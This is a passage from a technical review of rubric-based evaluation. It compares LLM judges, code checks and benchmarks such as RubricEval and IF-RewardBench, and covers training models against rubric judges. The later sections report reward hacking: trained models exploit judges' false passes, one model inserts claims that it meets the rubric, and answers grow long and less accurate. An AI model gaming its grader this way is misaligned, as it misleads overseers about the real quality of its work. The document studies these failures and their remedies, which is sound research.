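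| Checker | Right choice when the worse response broke only hard rules | Right choice when it broke only soft rules |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 60.6% | 13.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 31.5% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.7% | 45.3% |
| Code and QwQ-32B | 61.3% | 48.1% |

On the soft pairs, even the best checkers did worse than chance (50%), probably because ties counted as wrong. In the team's earlier system, each code check returns 0 or 1 and the score is the average. If two responses meet the same length and keyword rules but only one explains what the user asked for, code gives both the same score. A language model produces a tie whenever it accepts both responses or rejects both. Peng and colleagues do not explain how they scored ties, so this is an inference, but an accuracy of only 13.2% is hard to explain otherwise.

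If every wrong answer were a tie settled by a coin toss, code would be right about 57% of the time and QwQ about 74%. These are upper limits, because some of the wrong answers may have been real preferences for the worse response. The comparison shows that the language model detects many more differences in style and content than code does, but it doesn't show how often the model prefers the wrong response.

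The result reverses on the hard pairs, where code was right about twice as often as QwQ. QwQ did particularly badly on keyword and length rules, possibly because language models are poor at counting. So the better checker for a "content" rule depends on whether the rule requires particular words or a particular meaning.

Generated code can still make the usual string-matching mistakes. Peng and colleagues' prompt for generating checks includes a sample program for the rule that "huge" must appear three times. The program counts every occurrence of the string "huge", including the one in "hugely".

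Wen and colleagues report that GPT-4o labeled the pairs and object that no person verified the labels. Some of the "better" responses may therefore break a soft rule that GPT-4o overlooked.

### When code gets a rule about meaning

Dividing the work between code and a language model requires someone to sort the rules. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, have a language model do this separately for each instruction:

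1. The model lists the rules and writes a logical formula that connects them, such as "A, and either B or C".
2. It classifies each rule as logical (for example, a word count or a required keyword) or semantic.
3. It writes a program to check each logical rule and a short judging prompt for each semantic one.
4. A solver, a program that evaluates logical formulas, combines the results into a single verdict.

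The test set contained 820 outputs, of which 391 followed their instructions. Using GPT-4.1, the system had an F1 of 94.8%, compared with 69.1% for the same model used as a plain judge. The plain judge wrongly passed 347 of the 429 outputs that didn't follow their instructions, while the system passed only 23. However, the plain judge was a weak baseline, since passing every output would have given an F1 of about 65%.

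The test provides little evidence about coverage because its only semantic rules concern tone and topic, and Su and colleagues trace many of the plain judge's mistakes to word counts. But one informative failure came from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, which misclassified rules in 508 of the 820 instructions. It treated some topic rules as logical and wrote simple keyword checks for them, such as whether the text contained the word "education".

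The system then accepted only 24.5% of the outputs that followed their instructions, and its F1 fell to 37.3%, against 66.6% for GPT-4o-mini as a plain judge. Su and colleagues therefore call it worse than the plain judge. Its accuracy was slightly higher, however (60.4% against 54.1%), because the plain judge passed nearly everything. Neither is usable for checking coverage, since the system rejects most good answers, partly because it looks for words, and the plain judge accepts most bad ones.

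### How RubricEval chose its items

Pan and colleagues published the most detailed test of judges on single criteria in March 2026. They started with 4,273 instructions and 20,685 criteria from six benchmarks, including InfoBench and AdvancedIF. People had written or checked all the criteria. For each instruction, one of nine open models, chosen at random, wrote a response. Four judges (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of DeepSeek-V3.2) then helped to select the items:

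1. Each judge checked a response against its whole list of criteria at once. Pan and colleagues discarded every criterion on which all four agreed.
2. The judges considered each remaining criterion separately and gave reasons. If they now agreed, their verdict became the label and the item went into the "easy" set, which has 2,034 items.
3. If they still disagreed, two other models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read their reasons and decided. If those two agreed, the item went into the "hard" set, which has 1,452 items. Otherwise Pan and colleagues discarded it.

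The 3,486 items are about 17% of the original criteria and were selected because judges had disagreed about them. Accuracy on these items therefore does not measure the error rate on ordinary criteria.

The automatic labels are also imperfect. Two people labelled a random sample of 160 items and resolved their disagreements, and their final labels matched the automatic ones on 85.0% of items (κ = 0.70). A judge that always agreed with people should therefore score only about 85%.

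### Accuracy on content rules

Pan and colleagues divide the criteria into 13 types, three of which concern content. "Content inclusion" is the closest to coverage. Their example is the question about recommended stays, but the type also includes required keywords. "Content exclusion" covers things that must not appear, such as the letter "e" in a text. "Topic scope" requires all or part of a response to stay on a subject, as when four questions must relate to Greek mythology.

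| Type of criterion | GPT-4o | Qwen3-235B | o3-mini | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content inclusion | 72.3% | 77.1% | 80.6% | 86.8% |
| Content exclusion | 71.4% | 80.4% | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| Topic scope | 72.9% | 72.9% | 78.4% | 83.5% |
| All 13 types | 71.2% | 77.5% | 81.4% | 86.2% |

Content inclusion was about as hard as the average criterion. The choice of judge mattered much more, as GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b differed by 14.5 points. Perfect agreement with people would give about 85%, so there is no reason to treat 86.8% as worse than human.

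Topic scope was harder for three of the four judges. Pan and colleagues suggest that such criteria lack a clear standard. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether a question about a modern novel based on the *Odyssey* is "related to Greek mythology".

*IF-RewardBench* reports similar results using human labels. Wen and colleagues found that judges did better on numerical and format rules, which have explicit standards, and worst on rules about style or role-playing. They do not single out content rules as easy or hard, which is unsurprising because the category mixes keywords with structure and subject matter.

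The wording of a criterion may influence the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (September 2026) trained a program to predict judges' verdicts from the criterion alone. The program did better than chance, and keywords did not explain its success. The study does not claim to show a cause, and even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable, because responses meet some requirements more often than others. For example, "mentions a date" is easier to satisfy than "supports every claim with evidence".

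### One criterion at a time, or all at once

A judge can check the criteria one at a time, with a separate call for each, or all in one call. It can also reason before giving a verdict or give one immediately. Pan and colleagues tested all four combinations on a sample of their items. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that the response met and its accuracy on criteria that the response did not meet, so guessing scores 50%.

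| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, no reasoning | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| All at once, reasoning first | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| One at a time, no reasoning | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| One at a time, reasoning first | 77.4% | 82.2% |

Having the judge reason first added 7 to 9 points, and having it assess one criterion at a time added 7 to 12. Pan and colleagues think a judge given a long list may overlook some items.

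But the way they chose the items favours judging criteria one at a time. They kept a criterion only if the four judges had disagreed on it when judging the whole list together, and they labelled the easy items with the verdicts the judges agreed on when judging each criterion separately and giving reasons. GPT-4.1 was one of those judges, so its 95.7% on the easy items with the same method largely measures agreement with its own verdicts. On the hard items, where two other models decided the labels, judging separately with reasoning improved scores by only about 4 points for GPT-4.1 and 5 for Qwen2.5-32B.

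Other studies find smaller or opposite effects. *IF-CRITIC* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), by the team that later made *IF-RewardBench*, tested eight general models on four collections, giving them the rules both one at a time and as a whole list. The five ordinary models did better with one rule at a time, while the three reasoning models, o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, did better with the whole list. The team suggests that a model which reasons at length can use the list to work out how the rules relate.

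In the team's own collection, people judged 1,005 rules as followed and 406 as broken. If the published F1 scores pool all 1,411 rules, we can use them to estimate the number of each kind of error and see what changed.

| Judge | Rules presented | Broken rules detected (of 406) | Followed rules wrongly failed (of 1,005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | One at a time | 197 (49%) | 45 (5%) |
| GPT-4.1 | All at once | 166 (41%) | 21 (2%) |
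| o4-mini | One at a time | 289 (71%) | 111 (11%) |
| o4-mini | All at once | 281 (69%) | 60 (6%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | One at a time | 294 (72%) | 157 (16%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | All at once | 273 (67%) | 83 (8%) |

All three judges became more lenient when they saw the whole list. This mostly improved the two reasoning models' judgments, because they had been failing many good responses. GPT-4.1 was already lenient, and it became worse at detecting broken rules. The best method therefore depends on whether a judge tends to be too strict or too lenient, and on which error does more harm. These figures cover rules of every kind, so the balance could differ for content rules alone.

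The team also trained a 14-billion-parameter judge, which always receives the whole list. By the same calculation, it detected about 311 of the broken rules (77%) and wrongly marked about 55 of the others as broken. It did better than every general model in the table. The collection it was tested on has a different mix of instructions from its training data.

Results published from June 2026 onwards do not settle the question. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (September 2026) compared the two methods on RiceChem, a collection of students' chemistry answers graded against criteria. This is a content-coverage task because the criteria describe what a good answer should contain. For three judges on about 800 answer–criterion pairs, judging the whole list at once changed accuracy by −0.9, +0.7 and +2.2 points. All three 95% intervals include zero, so there is no good evidence of a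 difference, and none extends to a loss of more than 3.4 points.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (June 2026) tested many leading models on research reports and programming work. It found that judging criteria in batches saves effort but somewhat reduces accuracy, and that even advanced models' verdicts remain substantially noisy. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (August 2026) describes a possible cause of this noise: the verdict on one criterion can change with the other criteria on the list, even when the response stays the same.

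When answers are short and criteria are clear, as in a chemistry exam, an evaluator can probably check the whole list of criteria at once and avoid most of the calls. For long reports, it seems safer to compare the two methods on a labelled sample first.

### Judges miss violations

*IF-RewardBench* suggests that judges' main weakness is still missing violations, which in a coverage check means false passes. The benchmark has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses. People labeled whether each response followed each rule, except where the source benchmark supplied a program to check the rules. Responses followed about three quarters of the rules.

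| Judge | F1 on followed rules | F1 on broken rules |
|---|---|---|
| People (not those who made the labels) | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 |

All the judges score similarly on followed rules, which are common and easy for a lenient judge to get right, but their scores differ widely on broken rules. Even people scored only 0.744 on broken rules, so part of the difficulty lies in the rules themselves. In the original labelling, two annotators agreed on 92% of the verdicts, but κ was only 0.67 because most rules were followed.

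### How errors add up

Lenient and strict judges can give the same model very different scores. Pan and colleagues had three judges calculate the share of rules followed in Qwen2.5-7B's responses to CFBench, a Chinese benchmark with many kinds of rules. When the judges received all the rules at once and did not reason first, GPT-4o gave a score of 80% and GPT-5.1 gave 55%. When they received one rule at a time and reasoned first, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%.

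This comparison gives some evidence about ordinary use because, unlike the accuracy figures, it does not depend on items that Pan and colleagues chose for being disputed. If two judges' scores differ by 12 points, they disagree on at least 12% of the rules, and one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 12%. At least one of these judges was therefore wrong on 6% or more of the rules, even with the more careful method.

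A rough estimate from RubricEval is in the same range. If a judge is right on 97% of the criteria that Pan and colleagues left out and on 72% to 87% of the disputed ones (the four judges' range for content inclusion), its overall accuracy would be about 93% to 95%. The 97% is a reasonable assumption because the four judges' unanimous verdicts matched people's labels 96.6% of the time in a preliminary test.

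An AdvancedIF instruction has seven or eight criteria, so even a low error rate on each one adds up. If a judge is right on each criterion with probability *a*, and its errors are independent, it is right on all *n* criteria with probability *aⁿ*. For seven criteria at 95% accuracy, that is 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70, so the judge makes at least one mistake on about three responses in ten.

| Accuracy per criterion | 5 criteria all correct | 7 criteria all correct | 10 criteria all correct |
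|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 48% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 70% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 93% | 90% |

If errors were independent, a judge would need to be right on about 99.3% of single criteria to judge all seven correctly 95% of the time. A judge that is right on 95% of single criteria would get only about 70% of responses entirely right. Real errors are probably not independent, since a long or confusing response makes several mistakes likely at once. The same number of mistakes would then fall on fewer responses, and the 95% judge would get more than 70% of responses entirely right.

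The effect of a wrong verdict depends on how the benchmark combines verdicts. If the score is the share of criteria met, one wrong verdict out of seven changes a response's score by about 14 percentage points, and wrong approvals and wrong rejections partly cancel out over many responses. If a response has to meet every criterion, one wrong rejection fails it.

When GPT-4.1 checked one rule at a time, it wrongly failed an estimated 4.5% of followed rules and missed an estimated 51% of broken ones. If these errors were independent, a response that met all seven criteria would pass about 72% of the time (0.955⁷), and a response missing one required item would pass about 39% of the time (0.51 × 0.955⁶).

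Repeating the judgment and taking a majority vote helps a little. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen and colleagues ranked responses by the share of rules that a judge model marked as followed. With GLM-4.6 as the judge, the correlation with the correct ranking rose from 0.422 with one verdict per rule to 0.484 with a majority vote of five, but nine votes did no better than five. With Qwen3-32B, the correlation barely changed (0.285 to 0.296).

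## Language models trained to satisfy a coverage judge

When a judge wrongly passes a response in a benchmark, the score comes out too high. Developers also use judges to train models, where a false pass does more damage because the model learns to write more responses like the one that passed.

In this kind of training, each prompt has a rubric, and the model writes several responses to it. A judge marks each criterion as met (*g*ₖ = 1) or not met (*g*ₖ = 0). If criterion *k* has weight *w*ₖ, the reward for a response is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met:

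*R* = Σ *w*ₖ*g*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ.

The training program then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Suppose four responses earn 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, but the 0.7 includes 0.2 for a criterion that the response didn't meet. The average is 0.6, so training makes the fourth response more likely. Without the error, that response would have earned 0.5, which is below the corrected average of 0.55, and training would have made it less likely.

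Over thousands of prompts, training becomes a search for the judge's false passes. A vague sentence that earns credit on one prompt becomes slightly more common, so it appears in responses to other prompts, where it may earn credit again. False fails don't spread, because training makes the rejected wording rarer. Accuracy figures for ordinary responses, such as RubricEval's for content rules, can therefore be a poor guide to a judge's accuracy on responses from a model trained against it.

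### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a trained model's apparent progress consists of such errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on medical and science questions. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Developers still use judges like GPT-4o-mini partly because they are much cheaper.

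After every 25 training steps, the training judge and a panel of three stronger models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the model's responses to 300 test prompts per subject. A criterion was "newly credited" if the training judge marked it as met but had not done so 25 steps earlier. The credit counted as wrong if all three panel models marked the criterion as unmet.

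| Training judge | Subject | False passes before training (share of all criteria) | Wrong share of new credits during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Part of the gap between the 10.3% and the 39% comes from their different bases. The 10.3% is a share of all criteria, including the many that the judge correctly rejected. The panel gave the untrained model only about a quarter of the available credit in medicine, so if the samples are comparable, roughly a third of the weak judge's credits were already wrong before training began.

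The increase during training is also partly due to how "newly credited" is defined. A criterion that loses its credit and regains it counts as newly credited again. Once the model stops making real progress, many new credits will be borderline cases of this sort, so the share of new credits that are wrong can rise even if the model has found no new way to fool the judge.

But the model got worse by other measures. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 and then fell to 0.360 by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the model on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. Its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge kept its HealthBench gains.

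The figures for the strong judge are less certain than the contrast between the two judges. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with labels from medical and science experts, using older models' responses and different rubrics. In medicine, the panel's unanimous verdicts had an F1 (averaged over met and unmet criteria) of 80.5, compared with 80.2 for the strong judge and 76.3 for the weak judge. Since the strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, some of the credits the panel counted as wrong may have been right. The researchers call their rates lower bounds because the rates require unanimity, but this assumes that the panel is right whenever it is unanimous.

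### What the judges wrongly accept

In the four runs, the training judge wrongly gave credit 53,447 times. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the explanations from the training judge and the panel, then wrote a sentence on why the judge had failed. Mahmoud and colleagues grouped these sentences into six types, and a smaller model assigned each case to a type.

The sentences omit the subject matter by design, so the table uses invented examples based on criteria for an essay on the causes of the First World War. The shares for incomplete enumeration and concept substitution come from subtracting the other published figures.

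| Type of error | Share | Criterion | What the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing conjunct | 32.9% | Explains how alliances spread the war and why Britain joined | An explanation of the alliances only |
| Incomplete enumeration | 3.1% | Explains three causes | An explanation of two |
| Inferred content | 17.9% | States that Germany promised to back Austria-Hungary | "Austria-Hungary felt safe enough to attack Serbia." |
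| Missing supporting element | 16.6% | Says that naval rivalry raised tensions, with a reason | "Naval rivalry raised tensions." |
| Concept substitution | 8.3% | Describes the alliance between France and Russia | A description of the agreement between France and Britain |
| Topical alignment | 21.1% | Explains how nationalism helped to cause the war | "Nationalism was a major theme in pre-war Europe." |

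For a requirement such as "cover three causes", the error to worry about is incomplete enumeration, where a judge might accept two causes or a general statement that there were several. This is the rarest type of error, which is mildly encouraging because criteria that ask for a list of items, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X", carried 17.9% of the weight in a sample of rubrics for 500 prompts. But that low error rate probably doesn't extend to requirements that name their items. If the criterion is "discusses alliances, militarism and nationalism" and a judge accepts an essay that omits militarism, the error looks more like a missing conjunct, which is the most common type.

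Topical alignment is an error in which the judge passes an answer that mentions the required topic only superficially. The sentence about nationalism in the table is another bare-mention answer, and a judge that credits it does no better than a keyword check. About one in five wrong credits was of this kind.

Missing conjuncts, incomplete lists and missing supporting elements make up 52.6% of the wrong credits. In all of these cases, the judge gave full credit for partial coverage. The judge could answer only yes or no, whereas the TREC evaluation also had a "partial support" label. However, the judge's prompt already included an instruction to answer no if any part of a criterion was unmet, so repeating it is unlikely to fix the problem.

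The types overlap. In a published example of a missing conjunct, a judge accepted a statement that lacked the required distinction between two categories. That would also fit the definition of a missing supporting element, which includes a missing contrast. Mahmoud and colleagues report no comparison between the model's labels and human ones for this step, so the exact shares are less reliable than the broad finding that no single type dominates.

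### Why weak and strong judges fail alike

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the six types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. These proportions also barely changed between subjects or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect basic limits of checking responses against rubrics rather than weaknesses of one model.

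The rubrics could be a simpler explanation for the two judges' similar errors. If many criteria have two parts, any judge that makes mistakes will often miss one part. The same model also described every failure, which would make the errors look more alike, and both judges come from OpenAI. Comparing judges from several developers would better test whether the limits are general.

Whichever explanation is right, evaluators can use the six types as a list of test cases for any new judge. A stronger judge should fail fewer of these cases, but there is no reason to expect it to pass every case of any one type.

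### Removing the required content

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested more directly whether credit depends on the required content. They looked for what they call vacuous credit, in which a judge scores a criterion highly although the required information or action is completely absent.

In one example, a patient with a stent asks how often to go for checkups and whether this depends on the region. One criterion requires the model's response to include a question about where the patient lives. The response has no such question, only a statement that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

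The test used 1,000 responses that had received credit during training. GPT-5.5 edited each one in two ways. One edit removed everything that met a particular criterion but kept the generic statements. The other, a control, removed generic statements and kept the required content. Two judges graded the originals and both edited versions with the same prompt as in training.

| Judge | Credits kept after the required content was gone | Credits kept after generic statements were gone (control) |
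|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

GPT-4o-mini withdrew 18.0% of its credits when the required content was removed and 6.9% in the control, where only irrelevant text was removed. It therefore kept most of its credits even without the content that should have earned them. If the edits and the original credits were all correct, a perfect judge would have withdrawn all of its credits in the first case and none in the control.

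The 82% figure covers only criteria that GPT-4o-mini had already credited in responses from models in training, where its errors should be most common, so it can't be generalized to all texts that lack some required content. Some of these responses may never have contained the required content, in which case the edit had little to remove and the judge repeated an earlier mistake. GPT-5.5 may also have left some of the content in, and the judge would then have been right to keep crediting it.

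Even so, the test is worth reusing and easy to repeat. An evaluator can delete the required content from texts that a judge has passed and see whether the verdict changes. This doesn't require labeling a large collection first, although a person should check some of the edits.

### Separate scores for coverage and support

Fan and Yoon propose that the judge give each criterion three scores between 0 and 1. "Satisfaction" is whether the response fulfils the requirement, "coverage" is whether it contains the required information or action, and "support" is whether the response and the permitted evidence back this up. The lowest score counts:

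credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support).

If the response in the stent example never asks where the patient lives, a judge might still give it 0.9 for satisfaction, but a coverage score of 0 makes the credit 0. A response that states the wrong sample size for a study gets credit for coverage but fails on satisfaction.

The researchers trained small models with this reward and several other changes. The full method scored 2.46 points higher than ordinary training on the harder part of HealthBench and 3.17 points higher on a test of dental X-rays. Removing the evidence checks lowered these scores by 1.22 and 2.59 points. The checks seem to help, but each figure comes from a single training run, so variation between runs could account for some of the difference.

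One judge gives all three scores in the same reply, which weakens this remedy. If the judge treats a remark about regional guidelines as a request for a location, it can do the same when it scores coverage. Fan and Yoon do not report a deletion test with the three-score prompt, which would have shown whether the 82.0% and 69.8% figures fell.

The method also includes a check that doesn't depend on the judge's assessment of a criterion. A small model uses only the response to answer multiple-choice questions about facts that a good answer should contain. Training includes only questions that the small model gets wrong without the response, so if it answers correctly with the response, the response probably contains the fact. This is a sensible test for required facts, but it is harder to see how it would work for a required action, such as asking a question. Every version in the comparison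 included this check, so its separate effect is unknown.

### Making the judge quote its evidence

A judge that has to quote the passage which meets a criterion should find it harder to credit a passage that doesn't exist. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, used this method after a model they were training had learned to praise its own answers. (The first author is not the Wang of the essay study.)

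The model was first trained to imitate answers that a larger model wrote while it could see the rubric. It was then trained on science questions against a judge, Qwen3-32B. One question asked for the derivation of a formula in statistical physics. The model claimed that its response presented the derivation and was at least 7,000 words long, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks. Another model's response, which included actual formulas, got 0.648.

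In a separate run, the model learned to write outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it wrote a list of instructions that included providing a quantitative example and discussing the implications for performance, and the judge gave this response 30 out of 30 points.

Wang and colleagues searched 4,096 responses from the self-praising model for keywords and phrases that claimed correctness or mentioned the rubric, and flagged 3,082 of them (75.2%). Keyword matching was useful here because the model repeated a few phrases and the researchers only needed candidates for a second look. They then told the same judge, in a new prompt, to regrade the flagged responses, give no credit for bare claims, and quote supporting text for each content criterion. Finally, they removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or asked for an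 answer without giving one.

| Stage | Average score of all 4,096 responses |
|---|---|
| Original grading | 0.830 |
| New grading, before checks on the quotations | 0.422 |
| After checks on the quotations | 0.404 |

The average score fell by half. Almost all of the drop came from the new grading, and the later checks removed only another 0.018. The new prompt both prohibited credit for bare claims and required quotations, so it is impossible to tell how much the quotations contributed. A warning about self-praise alone might have caused most of the drop.

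It is also unclear how many good answers the stricter grading would reject. Wang and colleagues report that the average score for a model trained by their own method fell only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.889. However, only 1.7% of that model's responses contained the suspicious phrases. The rest kept their original scores, so the result provides very little evidence about how the stricter grading would treat ordinary answers.

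Quotations also don't prevent several of Mahmoud's error types. A program can confirm that the words "Nationalism was a major theme in pre-war Europe" occur in an essay, but the judge still has to decide whether they explain how nationalism helped to cause the war. If a criterion has two parts, the judge can quote a passage for one and miss the other. Some properties, such as balance across a whole text, have no single passage to quote. For these, the researchers' prompt for a different judge allows a verdict without a quotation.

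### Clearer criteria

Some of these errors come from vague criteria. Fan and Yoon give the example of a criterion that a response "considers the patient's location", which a remark about regional guidelines arguably meets. They would change the wording to "asks for the patient's location". During training, a language model proposed such revisions. The researchers' program accepted a revision only if it improved agreement with a reference panel and a separate review found that the requirement hadn't changed. By the end, 45.2% of the 10,448 criteria for HealthBench had a new description or label.

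Fan and Yoon then trained a fresh model with the final rubric. It scored 9.04 on the harder part of HealthBench, compared with 8.83 for the untrained model and 13.02 for the full method. They take this as evidence that a rubric has to change along with the model's errors. But in their main results, ordinary training with the original rubric scored 10.56, higher than training with the final rubric. It also did better on the dental test (23.18 against 21.78). These are single runs whose settings may differ in other ways, but they provide no evidence that clearer wording helps by itself.

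Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for gaps in a rubric before training starts. In one of their examples, a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Their program looks for such answers in a loop:

1. An attacker, which is a language model, writes a response that should meet every criterion but contains a serious defect.
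2. A judge checks that the response really gets full marks, and another model confirms that the defect is real and serious.
3. A repair model revises the rubric.
4. The program keeps the revision if the bad response now fails a criterion and a reviewing model approves the new wording.

The loop runs for up to seven rounds. Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better, counting how often the better one scored higher. Rubrics written directly by a language model ranked 70.11% of pairs correctly, the best competing method 73.97%, and the repaired rubrics 77.09%. Accuracy fell to 71.69% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing a response, so the concrete bad answers were important. Models trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

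Any mistake by the model that confirms defects goes into the rubric. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence about training is also indirect. They show that the trained models do well on other tests that correct for length and style, but they don't count how often the training judge gave credit wrongly.

Better wording has a more basic limit, because a judge can misapply a criterion that is already clear. In Mahmoud's study, a credit counted as wrong only if three different models rejected it, so the criterion was usually clear enough for those models to apply, yet the training judge had still granted the credit. Better wording could still help with missing conjuncts if the designer splits each compound criterion into single requirements, as Yang and colleagues do, so that the judge can't overlook part of one.

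### When fuller coverage makes answers worse

Even a judge that makes no mistakes can only reward what the rubric asks for. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model before and after training with the strong judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubrics, but preferred the untrained version on 78.4% without them.

They also rated both models' answers from 1 to 7. Completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80 and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89. The answers became almost three times as long. This is probably because about 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material.

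The panel rated responses under instructions to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. That is reasonable for medical advice, but it makes the result less surprising. On HealthBench, whose rubrics penalise more, overall quality fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger reversal with Qwen3-4B, another small open model. Training on medical rubrics raised its coverage score on HealthBench from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria, which the training didn't use, concern what the study calls "appropriateness", or whether a response gets the decision right for the particular user. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message, one of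 which was that the response should not bury the advice to see a doctor in a long text.

The researchers traced the incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measuring the change in reward.

| Edit | Change in reward (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Recommend a needless test | +0.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
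| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |

A model could therefore gain more from a superficial mention than it lost by leaving out the advice the patient most needed. The mention still had to be specific, because naming only the topic received no credit.

The size of the decline depends on the judge. Scores from DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell by the 28 points, but scores from a judge in the same family as the training judge fell by only 8 on the same criteria. DeepSeek's agreement with physicians was close to the physicians' agreement with one another (0.62 against 0.65), but clearly lower for criteria on complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). The researchers also had two judges compare answers without a rubric. The table gives the share of clear decisions that favoured the untrained model.

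| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

There is good evidence that training made answers worse in medicine. The evidence in science is contradictory, apparently because DeepSeek gave more weight to the extra completeness than to the extra length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. There is no such evidence in writing, where both judges overwhelmingly preferred the trained model.

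### Missing criteria or added points?

Mahmoud and colleagues blame rubrics that omit important failures. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead blames scoring criteria separately and adding up the points, which lets a model make up for a missing decision with easy extras. It proposes grouping the criteria into two to five sets and giving credit for a set only if the response meets every criterion in it. The full version of the method also rewrites each set as a short description that ends with a condition for failure, such as delaying urgent care.

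| Reward used in medical training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria scored separately and added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| The same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Grouped, rewritten and with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Scored separately, plus a criterion on directness, scope and fit | 34.2 | 33.7 |
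| Grouped and rewritten, plus that criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Length alone doesn't explain the loss, because answers that were 42% shorter did hardly any better. Grouping the criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points without changing their wording, so how they are added up matters. But adding one criterion recovered 8.2 points when the criteria were added up the old way, which supports Mahmoud's explanation almost equally well. Some improvement was to be expected, since the extra criterion asks for nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. Even with both changes, the trained model stayed 11 points below the untrained one.

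Coverage can improve without making answers less appropriate. Training the model to imitate a set of high-scoring answers, without rewards from a judge, raised coverage by about nine points and appropriateness from 54.1 to 66.3. The drop in appropriateness came from optimising the rubric score, and a developer who reports only that score would not notice the drop.

Grouping also conflicts with the advice to split compound criteria. A set that counts only if the response meets everything in it is one large compound criterion, and judges in Mahmoud's study overlooked missing parts of compound criteria more often than anything else. In the grouping method, the judge gives one verdict for the whole set. The judge could avoid this problem by marking each criterion separately and letting a program decide whether the set is complete.
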